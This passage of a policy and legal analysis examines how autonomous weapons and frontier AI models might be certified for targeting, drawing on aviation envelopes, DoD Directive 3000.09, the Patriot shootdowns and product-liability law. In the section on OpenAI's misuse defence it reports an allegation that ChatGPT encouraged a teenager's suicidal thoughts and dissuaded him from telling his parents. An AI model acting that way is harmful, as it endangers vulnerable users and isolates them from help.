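Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, take a similar view of terminal guidance, which completes an attack within narrow limits that a person has set, or takes over after jamming, as in the Ukrainian drones. They think the worries about it are generally limited to reliability, predictability and mistaken targets. The last row of the table helps to explain why. Suppose a pilot has steered the drone to a place where half the objects in view are enemy vehicles. If the system finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything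 else, about 99% of the objects it flags will be enemy vehicles. If the same software had to search the whole district, only about half would be.

Reliability is still a serious worry for such weapons. Wood and colleagues mention a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose makers trained its software on more than 800,000 frames. That is about four to nine hours of video, which they doubt is enough. The length of the footage is a poor guide, since 800,000 views of one tank would be much worse training data than 800,000 different scenes. A buyer would need to know how many vehicles, places and kinds of weather the frames cover, and how the missile performed in trials on scenes that were not in the training data.

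Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon seems to cover both a drone that picks a target in its last kilometre and an agent that hunts for targets across a city for days. Testers could plausibly gather enough evidence to clear the drone for particular conditions, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for the agent. The moral objections to machine targeting also have less force for the drone if its pilot chose the target, though they regain their force if the software is allowed to pick a new one after the link to the pilot drops.

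## Certification envelopes and who approves a weapon for use

An aircraft's certification envelope is the range of conditions in which its maker has tested it and an authority has approved it. The aircraft may fly safely outside that range, but nobody has shown that it does, and pilots may not carry passengers there. A developer that cleared a drone's targeting software for open farmland in daylight would be giving it the same kind of envelope.

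### How an airliner gets its limits

The maker begins by proposing limits, such as the highest speed, the heaviest take-off weight and the load factor, which is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. The load factor is 1 in level flight and rises in a sharp pull-up or a tight turn. Makers cannot set it as low as they like. For transport aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the structure to be strong enough for a load factor of at least

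2.1 + 24,000 / (*W* + 10,000),

where *W* is the maximum take-off weight in pounds. The figure may never be less than 2.5 and need not exceed 3.8. A 20,000-pound aircraft therefore needs 2.9. Above 50,000 pounds the formula gives less than 2.5, so nearly all airliners share the minimum of 2.5. In the opposite direction, when the air pushes the wings down, the limit is −1 at speeds up to the design cruising speed.

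The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) adds a safety factor of 1.5, so an airliner's wing must hold at a load factor of 3.75. The extra strength is there in case a part is weak or a calculation is wrong, and pilots may not use it. The rules also accept a lower limit if the aircraft has features that make that limit impossible to exceed.

The maker then tests up to the limits, starting well inside them. Engineers apply loads to a wing on the ground, and test pilots fly a little faster or higher each time, continuing only if the last measurements matched the predictions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, checks the evidence and flies some of the tests itself. If it is satisfied, it issues a type certificate, and the limits go into the flight manual.

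Some failures are too rare to turn up in test flights. *AC 25.1309-1*, the FAA's guidance on system safety, limits the average probability of each system failure that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among roughly 100 possible catastrophic system failures per aircraft gives one in a billion per flight hour for each.

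Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test software to that rate. Makers instead install backups so that no single fault is catastrophic, and they calculate the chance that several parts fail together. For software, they follow a strict development process in which engineers write down every requirement and trace it to the code that fulfils it. The FAA's guidance is voluntary, and its current edition, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), says some probabilities cannot be calculated. For example, emergency evacuations vary too much, so the FAA asks for particular design features or demonstrations for escape slides and emergency lighting.

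Regulators can widen the envelope after approval if new evidence supports it. US rules long kept twin-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport in case an engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow two hours for aircraft whose engines had a good enough record, and in 1988 it began to allow three. Two hours required no more than about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours in service, and three hours required no more than about 0.02.

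The process works only if the authority reviews design changes. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far an automatic system could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it had given the FAA still used the lower figure. That system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress then told the FAA to require clearer documentation of how systems fail and how quickly pilots respond.

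### When the state approves its own equipment

Each US armed service approves its own aircraft, drawing its criteria mostly from MIL-HDBK-516C, a 2014 Defense Department handbook on airworthiness. Engineers choose the criteria that apply to a new aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, and agree on how the maker will show that it meets each one. An airworthiness authority within the service then decides whether to approve one configuration of the aircraft for flight within stated limits. But the criteria cover flying safely and releasing weapons without damaging the aircraft, so an armed drone could meet all of them and still attack a civilian vehicle.

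MIL-STD-882E, the Department's standard for system safety, covers hazards of every kind. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and its probability over the life of the equipment. They try to design the hazard out. If they can't, they add safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. An official must accept whatever danger remains, called the residual risk. If a hazard could kill someone and its probability is between one in 1,000 and one in 100, the standard rates it a high risk, and only the service's senior acquisition executive can accept it. If the probability is below one in a million, the programme manager can accept it. A representative of the equipment's users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

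An airline executive cannot accept a risk above the one-in-a-billion limit, but under the military standard a sufficiently senior official can in principle accept any risk. The military rule is defensible because soldiers can also die while they wait for better equipment, and there is at least a record of who signed.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires autonomous weapons to undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

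Three senior officials also have to approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials check that the lawyers have finished their review, that trained operators can understand the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

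The approval does not extend to a substantially different version. The weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. Commanders have to use it in keeping with its testing and approval. These rules amount to an envelope, though the directive never uses that word.

In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the two senior reviews, but not the testing. Some weapons never need the reviews, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service explains that the "human judgment" it requires can be a commander's decision to use the weapon in a particular place. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the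 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and noted that it had not radically changed the 2012 original.

The text calls for "sufficient confidence" but contains no error rate. Under its definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, holds that post, so the Department's negotiator was also responsible for the kind of threshold that neither side has published.

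On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December. The Department has to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

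Other changes in 2026 would strengthen some checks on weapons and weaken others. The memorandum orders standard methods for testing AI in national security, but also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law, require weapons to record how they select targets, and create a database of failures and near misses. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. In November Hegseth issued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent,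 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it.

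The Army had approved the Patriot for use against both aircraft and missiles. The system worked largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, when many of the objects in the sky would be hostile and crews would have no time to examine each one. The rules in 2003 also let a crew fire in self-defence at a missile heading for its radar.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising a radar-homing missile covered every such missile in the world, although Iraq had so few types that the criteria could have been much narrower. A descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification signal did not get through. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had prepared them to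 recognise threats but not false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign in a 2005 report. Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles, with good results. In the same weeks, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile engaged. The units had so many chances to observe friendly aircraft that even a very unlikely error was going to happen. The task force criticised training that had taught operators to trust the software, and recommended giving operators more control.

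It is hard to say that anyone broke the Patriot's limits. Both batteries were doing their job of defending troops against missiles. The proportion of friendly aircraft in the sky had changed, but the reviews do not describe any limit on that. An envelope can leave out the condition that turns out to matter most. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, has written that earlier trials had already revealed such misclassifications. If so, acting on those results would have helped more than further testing.

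A Patriot battery that defends a base against missiles would probably be exempt from the senior reviews today because it is a supervised system that attacks equipment. The exemption makes some sense, since the crew has seconds to react and a missile has nobody on board, but it also covers the weapons whose errors are best documented.

### An envelope for a loitering munition

Suppose a company builds a loitering munition like the one Horowitz described, with a vision model that recognises tanks. The munition would need both senior reviews, because under the directive a model of tank is a type of target and not a specific group that an operator has selected. The table gives invented figures for an envelope that the company might propose.

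| Condition | First approval | What keeps the munition within it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Tanks of two named models | The vision model |
| People nearby | No attack if anyone is on foot within 50 metres | The vision model |
| Area | A box of open farmland, 10 km on each side, with no villages | Navigation software |
| Time | 30 minutes of flight, starting within an hour of a report of tanks in the box | A timer, and the commander |
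| Weather | Daylight, with no snow, rain or smoke | The commander |
| Permitted error | Flags at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a tank, and finds at least 90% of tanks | Trials before approval |

Statistically, the maker would need about 3,000 trials on different civilian vehicles, filmed in these conditions, with no false flags. It would also have to test separately how well the model detects people on foot, because the rule about them protects a crew trying to surrender.

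Now suppose the box holds 20 tanks and 100 cars and tractors. A model that just meets the limits would flag 18 tanks and, on average, 0.1 civilian vehicles, so about one strike in 180 would be wrong. If the tanks have left, every strike is wrong, and the chance that the munition finds a civilian vehicle to attack is 1 − 0.999^100, or nearly 10%. That makes the same software in the same field almost 20 times as likely to hit a civilian vehicle. The time limit may therefore protect farmers more than a better vision model would. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* raises a similar problem with a swarm sent after one formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one.

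The timer is like the design features that qualify an aircraft for a lower load limit, because it works without anyone having to remember it. The weather limit depends on an officer to apply it, and that officer may be under attack when the snow starts. Users can also set tighter limits than the engineering requires. Just Security notes that Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators make the final decision on each attack.

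To widen the envelope, the maker would collect evidence in a new condition and go back to the reviewers. Adding snow might mean filming another 3,000 vehicles. But trials in snow at noon and in clear weather at dusk don't show what happens in snow at dusk. Five such yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations, or 96,000 vehicles at 3,000 each. In practice, testers would pick the combinations that worry them most. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American forces should gather this kind of experience in training exercises now, because Russia is gathering it in Ukraine. Exercises are probably the best source short of war, although the opposing side rarely tries as hard to deceive as a real enemy would.

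### When the component is a frontier model

If the company replaced its vision model with a frontier model and kept the rest of the table, little would change, and a simpler program could do the same job. A buyer would want a frontier model for orders like "keep the armoured column from reaching the bridge". Testers would then have no list of target types to test against, since the model might decide to attack tanks, fuel trucks or the bridge. The Department's AI principles, which the directive repeats, require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within them.

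Frontier models also lack the kind of specification that the safety case for aviation software depends on. Engineers can trace a line of flight-control code to the requirement it fulfils, but no one wrote a requirement for each thing a language model does, and reading its billions of parameters would not reveal one. MIL-STD-882E calls for analysis of the requirements, design and code of software that controls dangerous equipment by itself, but a trained model has little of any of these to analyse.

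The FAA's approach to evacuations suggests a way around this. Where no one can calculate a probability, the authority can ask for design features and demonstrations. For a weapon, the features could be a timer, a fixed area and a separate simple program that blocks any command outside a short list. Testers could check these features thoroughly, and the features would limit where and when the model could do harm. But the program cannot check whether an object the model classifies as a tank is one, so testers would still need trials to measure the error rate within those limits.

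Updates also complicate certification, because a new version of a frontier model can behave differently on any input. It therefore plausibly counts as a substantial change to the "system algorithms" and needs a new review. The June memorandum's call for agencies to adopt the most advanced models rapidly is in tension with this need for review. But the memorandum also forbids suppliers to modify a model in use without the government's knowledge and approval. This restriction should help certification by keeping the version that reviewers approved in service.

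It is harder to see how a frozen model would meet the directive's requirement for quick reprogramming. The munition's maker could retrain its own tank classifier on new pictures, but the Department cannot retrain Claude because only Anthropic can.

Makers of certified aircraft also learn from use. They have to report serious failures to the FAA, and years of engine records justified letting twin-engined airliners fly further from airports. Anthropic cannot see how the Department uses Claude, so it would not know that Claude had confused a tractor with a tank unless somebody told it. The incident database proposed in the Senate draft could fill part of this gap if suppliers had access to it.

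The directive covers weapons, and it is unclear whether a planning model at headquarters counts as one. The CSIS analysis proposes counting any software that can select and engage targets without an operator as an autonomous weapon, even if it runs only on a server. A frontier model that commands drones would then need the same reviews as the drones, but a model that only recommends targets would not.

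### The customer's reply

A developer needs much less evidence to defend "we have not certified our model for this" than "our model is not reliable enough for this". The first statement requires only a record of what the company has tested, while the second is about an error rate, which Anthropic has not measured. The first also does not imply that machines should never choose targets or that the customer is careless.

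The claim is narrower than the aviation term suggests, because no outside authority certifies frontier models for weapons. The FAA also judges equipment as installed in an aircraft, and a model's performance in a weapon would likewise depend on the cameras, data links and crew. Anthropic could say where it has tested Claude, but the weapon's builder and the Department would be needed to certify a weapon that contains Claude.

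The Department can reply that it will do the testing and accept the risk itself, as it already does with everything else it buys. It has test ranges, classified pictures of enemy vehicles, and officials who answer to an elected government and whose job is to sign for residual risk. The maker of a missile does not decide when to fire it. On this view, if a use is untested, the Department should test it, and the supplier has no grounds to forbid it.

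Horowitz told Schneider that armed forces have a strong incentive to make sure weapons work, because commanders and operators stake their own lives on them. He also found it hard to imagine a weapon run by a large language model passing the Pentagon's review. If he is right, the Department gives up little for now by accepting Anthropic's limit, and Anthropic would risk little by dropping it. The Department and Anthropic disagree about whether the review can be trusted to stay as strict as it is, and who should make the final decision if it doesn't.

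The developer has several answers. One is that the Department can measure Claude's errors but cannot correct them, so making Claude fit for a weapon would take the kind of cooperation Amodei offered. Another is that officials must know roughly how large a risk is to accept it properly. Without any estimate, an official who signs is mostly agreeing to take the blame. Signing for a one-in-1,000 chance of a wrong strike is a decision that others can examine later.

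The military standard requires the agreement of the people who will use the equipment. A more difficult problem is that nobody in that process represents the farmers in the area where the weapon will operate, who also bear the risk. The Department can fairly answer that this is true of artillery as well, and that the law of war exists to protect those farmers. But an officer weighing the danger artillery poses to a nearby farm can use firing tables, which engineers compiled from many test rounds, to see how far shells tend to stray. No such table exists for a frontier model choosing targets.

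An aircraft's maker tests first and receives permission afterwards, whereas the Department wanted Anthropic to give up its restriction before any testing. The Department can fairly say that a contract term is not an order to attack, since the directive would still require tests and reviews before a weapon was used. However, the Department can rewrite the directive or waive the reviews.

A developer worried about this could make permission depend on certification. Its contract could allow the model in any weapon that has passed the tests and both senior reviews in the 2023 directive without a waiver, for use within a written envelope. OpenAI's agreement partly does this by citing the directive for testing, but the published clause does not mention the senior reviews. The Department might refuse such a term because it would bind the Department to rules it can otherwise change. If a customer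 ignored the envelope, someone would also have to decide who pays, as courts have done many times for ordinary products.

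## Product misuse and what a warning or a prohibition does for the maker

American law on dangerous products is mostly state law, so the rules differ between states. The usual starting point is the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the rules on products published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not binding until a court adopts it, but many courts have adopted parts of it.

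### What counts as a defect

Under section 1, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes. Section 2, which Open Casebook reprints, divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

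A missile has a manufacturing defect if a worker soldered its fuse badly. Trained models hardly ever have such defects, because every copy is identical. If a targeting program mistakes buses for troop carriers, an injured passenger would have to claim a design defect and describe a better design, such as a program that holds fire when the camera and the heat sensor disagree. The passenger could also allege a warning defect if the maker knew about the error and told nobody.

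A product can therefore make errors without being defective. Suppose a program wrongly flags one bus in 1,000 and no reasonable design would do better. A court might find no design defect, even though a developer with a stricter threshold would call the program unreliable.

### Uses the maker should expect

In 1963 the California Supreme Court made a toolmaker pay a man injured by its home workshop machine, because the machine was unsafe for its intended use. According to *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, published by In Compliance, the version of the Restatement of Torts that soon followed did not hold makers liable for injuries from mishandling or excessive use. The 1998 version bases liability on foreseeable risks instead, and makers can foresee a good deal of misuse.

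Everyone knows that people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so if a chair collapses under someone standing on it, a label reading "for sitting only" will probably not protect the maker from liability. The maker would have a much better defence against a claim by someone hurt climbing a stack of four chairs.

The maker's statements help a court decide which uses count as misuse. If a company advertises a drone for spraying crops and forbids flights over crowds, a customer who flies it over a concert has misused it. The flight may still have been foreseeable, and the ban may even be evidence of that, because companies seldom forbid things that nobody would try. The company's conduct also matters, and a ban does little to protect the company if its sales staff help concert organisers choose a drone.

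In Compliance also asks whether a surprising misuse becomes foreseeable once the maker learns that some customers have tried it. The answer is unclear and usually depends on a judge and jury. A developer that learned from the news that a customer was building weapons with its model would face the same uncertainty.

A maker also has a duty to warn of risks that it knows or should know about, unless they are obvious. Courts hold it to the knowledge of an expert in its field, so failing to test is a weak excuse for not knowing about a risk. A warning does not replace a safer design. If a maker could cheaply fit a guard over a blade, a warning label is unlikely to be enough. The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. A supplier can often rely on an expert buyer to pass a warning on, but less so if it has reason to think the buyer won't.

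Most states reduce an injured user's damages in proportion to the user's carelessness. When the victim is a bystander who was not at fault, the user's carelessness may shift part of the liability to the user, but it does not reduce the bystander's total damages.

### Makers of parts

A language model inside a weapon is a component, and section 5 of the Restatement covers the liability of component sellers. The seller is liable if the component is defective and the defect causes harm. If the component is sound, the seller is liable only if it substantially participated in building the component into the finished product, and this made the product defective. *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, explains that a seller who did not take part also avoids liability for failing to warn about the finished product. Tennessee is one of the states that follow section 5, which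 its Supreme Court adopted in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001).

The usual justification is that a company selling the same screws to thousands of factories cannot study every machine they go into, and the factories know far more about their machines than it does. This is true even if the company could guess that some of its screws would end up in something dangerous. The justification also applies to a developer that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of strangers, but not to one whose engineers work alongside a few large customers.

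A supplier takes part in a customer's design only if it does more than fill an order. A company that makes a chip to a customer's drawing has probably not taken part, but one whose engineers help redesign a heart monitor around the chip probably has. A developer that retrained its model on an arms maker's pictures of tanks would be in a similar position to the second company.

The best-known cases involved Teflon, which DuPont sold in the 1980s to Vitek, a small Texas company that made jaw implants. DuPont had told Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use, pointed to research in which Teflon implants wore away inside the body, and left Vitek to rely on its own medical judgment. The implants broke up in patients' jaws and Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. Federal appeals courts ruled for DuPont because the Teflon was sound and Vitek had designed the implant.

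Many suppliers exclude certain uses in their standard terms. For years, Texas Instruments' terms for ordinary chips ruled out life support unless officers of both companies signed a separate agreement, and ruled out military use unless Texas Instruments had labelled the chip military-grade. The buyer had to cover Texas Instruments' losses from any use outside those terms. Sun Microsystems' licence for its Java software stated that Java was not designed for running nuclear plants. Apple's iTunes terms forbade using the software to develop missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

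The chip and Java clauses are reliability restrictions, because the maker could lift them for a version that passed the right tests. Apple's clause mostly repeats US law. None of these clauses binds an injured patient, who signed nothing. Such a clause can require the buyer to repay the maker, and it can help show that the maker did not intend or take part in the excluded use. But the buyer's promise to repay is worth very little if the buyer goes bankrupt, as Vitek did.

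### OpenAI's misuse defence

OpenAI has cited its terms of use in defending a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked with ChatGPT for months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after his death. According to the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they believe ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling them.

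In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It cited terms that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards or use it for self-harm (Lawler, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

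"Unforeseeable" is the weakest claim in OpenAI's list. A company that forbids its users to seek help with self-harm, and trains its product to direct them to counsellors, has plainly considered that some users will ask. The terms are better evidence that the use was unintended, but that does not excuse a maker who should have expected it. The terms also bind a 16-year-old only weakly, because minors can usually cancel their contracts. The argument about causation is separate and could succeed even if the misuse defence failed.

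No court seems to have ruled on the misuse defence by early December 2026. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit against OpenAI over a murder and suicide while similar state cases went ahead, but that ruling was about which court should hear the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In October the law group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against the company.

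A suit against another company, Character.AI, dealt more with components. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let nearly all of Megan Garcia's claims over her son's death go ahead, according to the Center for Humane Technology, which backed the suit. These included claims against Google, partly on the theory that it had helped build its language model into Character.AI's chatbots. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The judge had accepted that a chatbot app can be a product and a language model a component of it, although the Restatement defines products mainly as physical things.

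### Suits over military equipment

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows people to sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, except over combatant activities in time of war and decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgment. In *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court also barred members of the armed forces from suing the government over injuries in the course of their service. An injured person may therefore be able to sue only the company that made the equipment.

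The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) gives such companies a defence. David Boyle, the copilot of a Marine helicopter, survived a crash off Virginia Beach in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. The escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded his father $725,000 against the manufacturer, Sikorsky. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that state law cannot make a supplier liable for the design of military equipment if:

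1. the government approved fairly detailed specifications for it;
2. what the supplier delivered matched those specifications; and
3. the supplier told the government of any danger in its use that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment often means trading safety against effectiveness in combat, which is a discretionary decision. If juries could second-guess that decision by holding suppliers liable, suppliers would raise their prices. The conditions about specifications ensure that an officer, and not only the company, considered the feature. The condition about warnings removes a temptation to hide known dangers, since a supplier that reveals one may lose the contract. But unlike the ordinary duty to warn, that condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so it gives suppliers some reason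 not to test.

Scalia wrote that if the military orders stock helicopters by model number, it has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens, and the defence does not apply. Similarly, if the government specifies only the cooling capacity of an air conditioner, the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. A frontier model that the Department bought off the shelf looks like the stock helicopter, since no officer specified how it should tell a bus from a tank. In a 1993 case about replacement parts for a warplane, however, Judge Newman and his colleagues held that knowledge can make up for a missing specification, so the defence can apply when the government reorders a part knowing that its design is defective.

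Courts have built a broader defence on the exception for combat. Relatives of people who died on the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 sued the makers of Aegis, the ship's computerised air-defence system, arguing that design defects had contributed to the crew's mistaking the airliner for a fighter. They lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The judges reasoned that neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in an authorised action, even if the crew chose the target by mistake. One judge noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates without acknowledging any wrongdoing.

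In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit extended the idea from equipment to services. Iraqis who alleged abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison sued the companies that had supplied the Army's interpreters and some of its interrogators. Two of the three judges rejected the claims because the companies' staff were working as part of a military mission under military control. They described the purpose of the combat exception as "the elimination of tort from the battlefield" (tort is the law of civil wrongs).

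The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026. A Taliban operative who worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan for a subcontractor of Fluor, an engineering company, had made a bomb on the base and set it off in 2016, killing five people and wounding 17. Among the wounded was Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had stopped to question him. The Army put most of the blame on Fluor, which had not supervised the man as its contract required. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law protects a contractor when the government directed it to do what led to the suit, but not when the contractor departed from its instructions, even in a war zone.

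Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the trial would put military decisions before a jury, starting with the decision to let a former Taliban member onto the base. His worry seems stronger for a mistaken strike than for poor supervision of a workman, because a jury would have to consider why a commander launched the weapon there.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the ruling also overrides the D.C. Circuit's test, and notes that Congress could restore the protection by statute. The effect on *Koohi* is harder to predict. The Ninth Circuit's point about people under attack may survive, because nobody had directed force at Hencely. But its judges never asked whether the Navy had approved the Aegis features the relatives complained about, and a court today probably would.

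### When a sale makes the seller an accomplice

A developer might also fear sharing the blame for a customer's wrongdoing, even if its model worked as designed. The Supreme Court considered a similar kind of liability in June 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against seven American gun makers over guns that had reached drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over other people's crimes. Mexico tried to get around it by arguing that the companies had aided unlawful sales.

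Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) summarises Justice Elena Kagan's view that aiding a crime requires "conscious" and "culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". A merchant does not participate in that sense merely by knowing that some buyers will misuse the goods. Reason's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes a passage in which she adds that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer it fails to keep within the law. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* points out that the ruling does not give manufacturers blanket immunity. A seller that takes deliberate steps to promote a crime can still be liable.

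The gun statute does not cover AI models, but Kagan's account of aiding relies on general principles that would probably apply to a developer. A developer would not become an accomplice by selling a model to an army that might one day break the law of war, but it could by knowingly helping to plan a particular unlawful attack. A ban on autonomous targeting is good evidence that the developer did not want to help with unlawful attacks. The lack of a ban would prove very little, so fear of becoming an accomplice is a weak reason for adopting a ban.

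### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. It covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer whether its model runs on the customer's device or in the cloud.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and no contract term can limit the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, unless the component maker proves that the defect came from the finished product's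 design or from instructions given by the finished product's maker.

Unlike the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes, the European Union directive has no exclusion for weapons or armed forces. It excludes only such things as nuclear accidents and free software that nobody supplies commercially. The directive therefore seems to cover a munition that a company sells to a European army, but it does not cover one that an American company sells to the Pentagon if the munition never reaches the European market. Even where the directive applies, it is unclear how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a weapon designed to destroy vehicles, and national rules on lawsuits over combat may block a claim.

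### A munition that hits a bus

Suppose an American arms maker builds a loitering munition around a frontier model, without the developer's knowledge and against its terms, which forbid autonomous targeting. The Army launches the munition over farmland to look for armoured vehicles, and the model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The strike kills a local farm worker and badly wounds an American sergeant who was travelling with him.

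Neither the sergeant nor the worker's family can win damages from the United States, because *Feres* bars the sergeant's suit and the combat exception bars the family's. The sergeant will receive medical care and disability payments. The Army may offer the family a condolence payment without admitting fault. One Abu Ghraib plaintiff obtained $5,000 under the Foreign Claims Act, but that Act does not cover harm from combat.

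Both then turn to the arms maker. Suppose the Army approved a specification that named the model and allowed it to flag one civilian vehicle in 1,000. If the munition performs at that level, it conforms to the specification even though it hit a bus. That meets two of the three conditions in *Boyle*, and the suit depends on the third, which concerns what the arms maker told the Army about the munition's dangers. If the Army ordered only "a munition that finds armour", the arms maker chose the model itself and is in the same position as the company that built the air conditioner.

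The worker's family faces an extra obstacle, because the arms maker will cite *Koohi* and argue that it owed no duty to people in an area under attack. The family can reply that the crew of the *Vincennes* decided to fire at the airliner, whereas no soldier decided to attack the bus. After *Hencely*, the combat exception should protect a contractor only if its actions can reasonably count as "the military's own conduct or decision". The arms maker will answer that a commander decided to launch the munition there. No court seems to have settled this question, which resembles the responsibility gap that Sparrow described.

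The developer has a better defence than the arms maker. It did not help to build the weapon, so under section 5 the plaintiffs have to show that the model itself is defective, which will be hard if the model does well at the work it is sold for. Their best argument may be that the developer could reasonably have trained the model to refuse to pick targets, and that a model that does not refuse is badly designed. The developer can reply that such a refusal would also block harmless work, such as sorting satellite pictures for historians. Whether the plaintiffs then succeed depends partly on the wording of the developer's terms.

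Suppose first that the terms contain a reliability warning that the model sometimes mistakes buses for military vehicles in poor light, that nobody has tested it for targeting, and that customers must not let it choose targets by itself. The developer then has a strong defense to a failure-to-warn claim, much as DuPont did, because it gave an expert buyer the specific fact that mattered.

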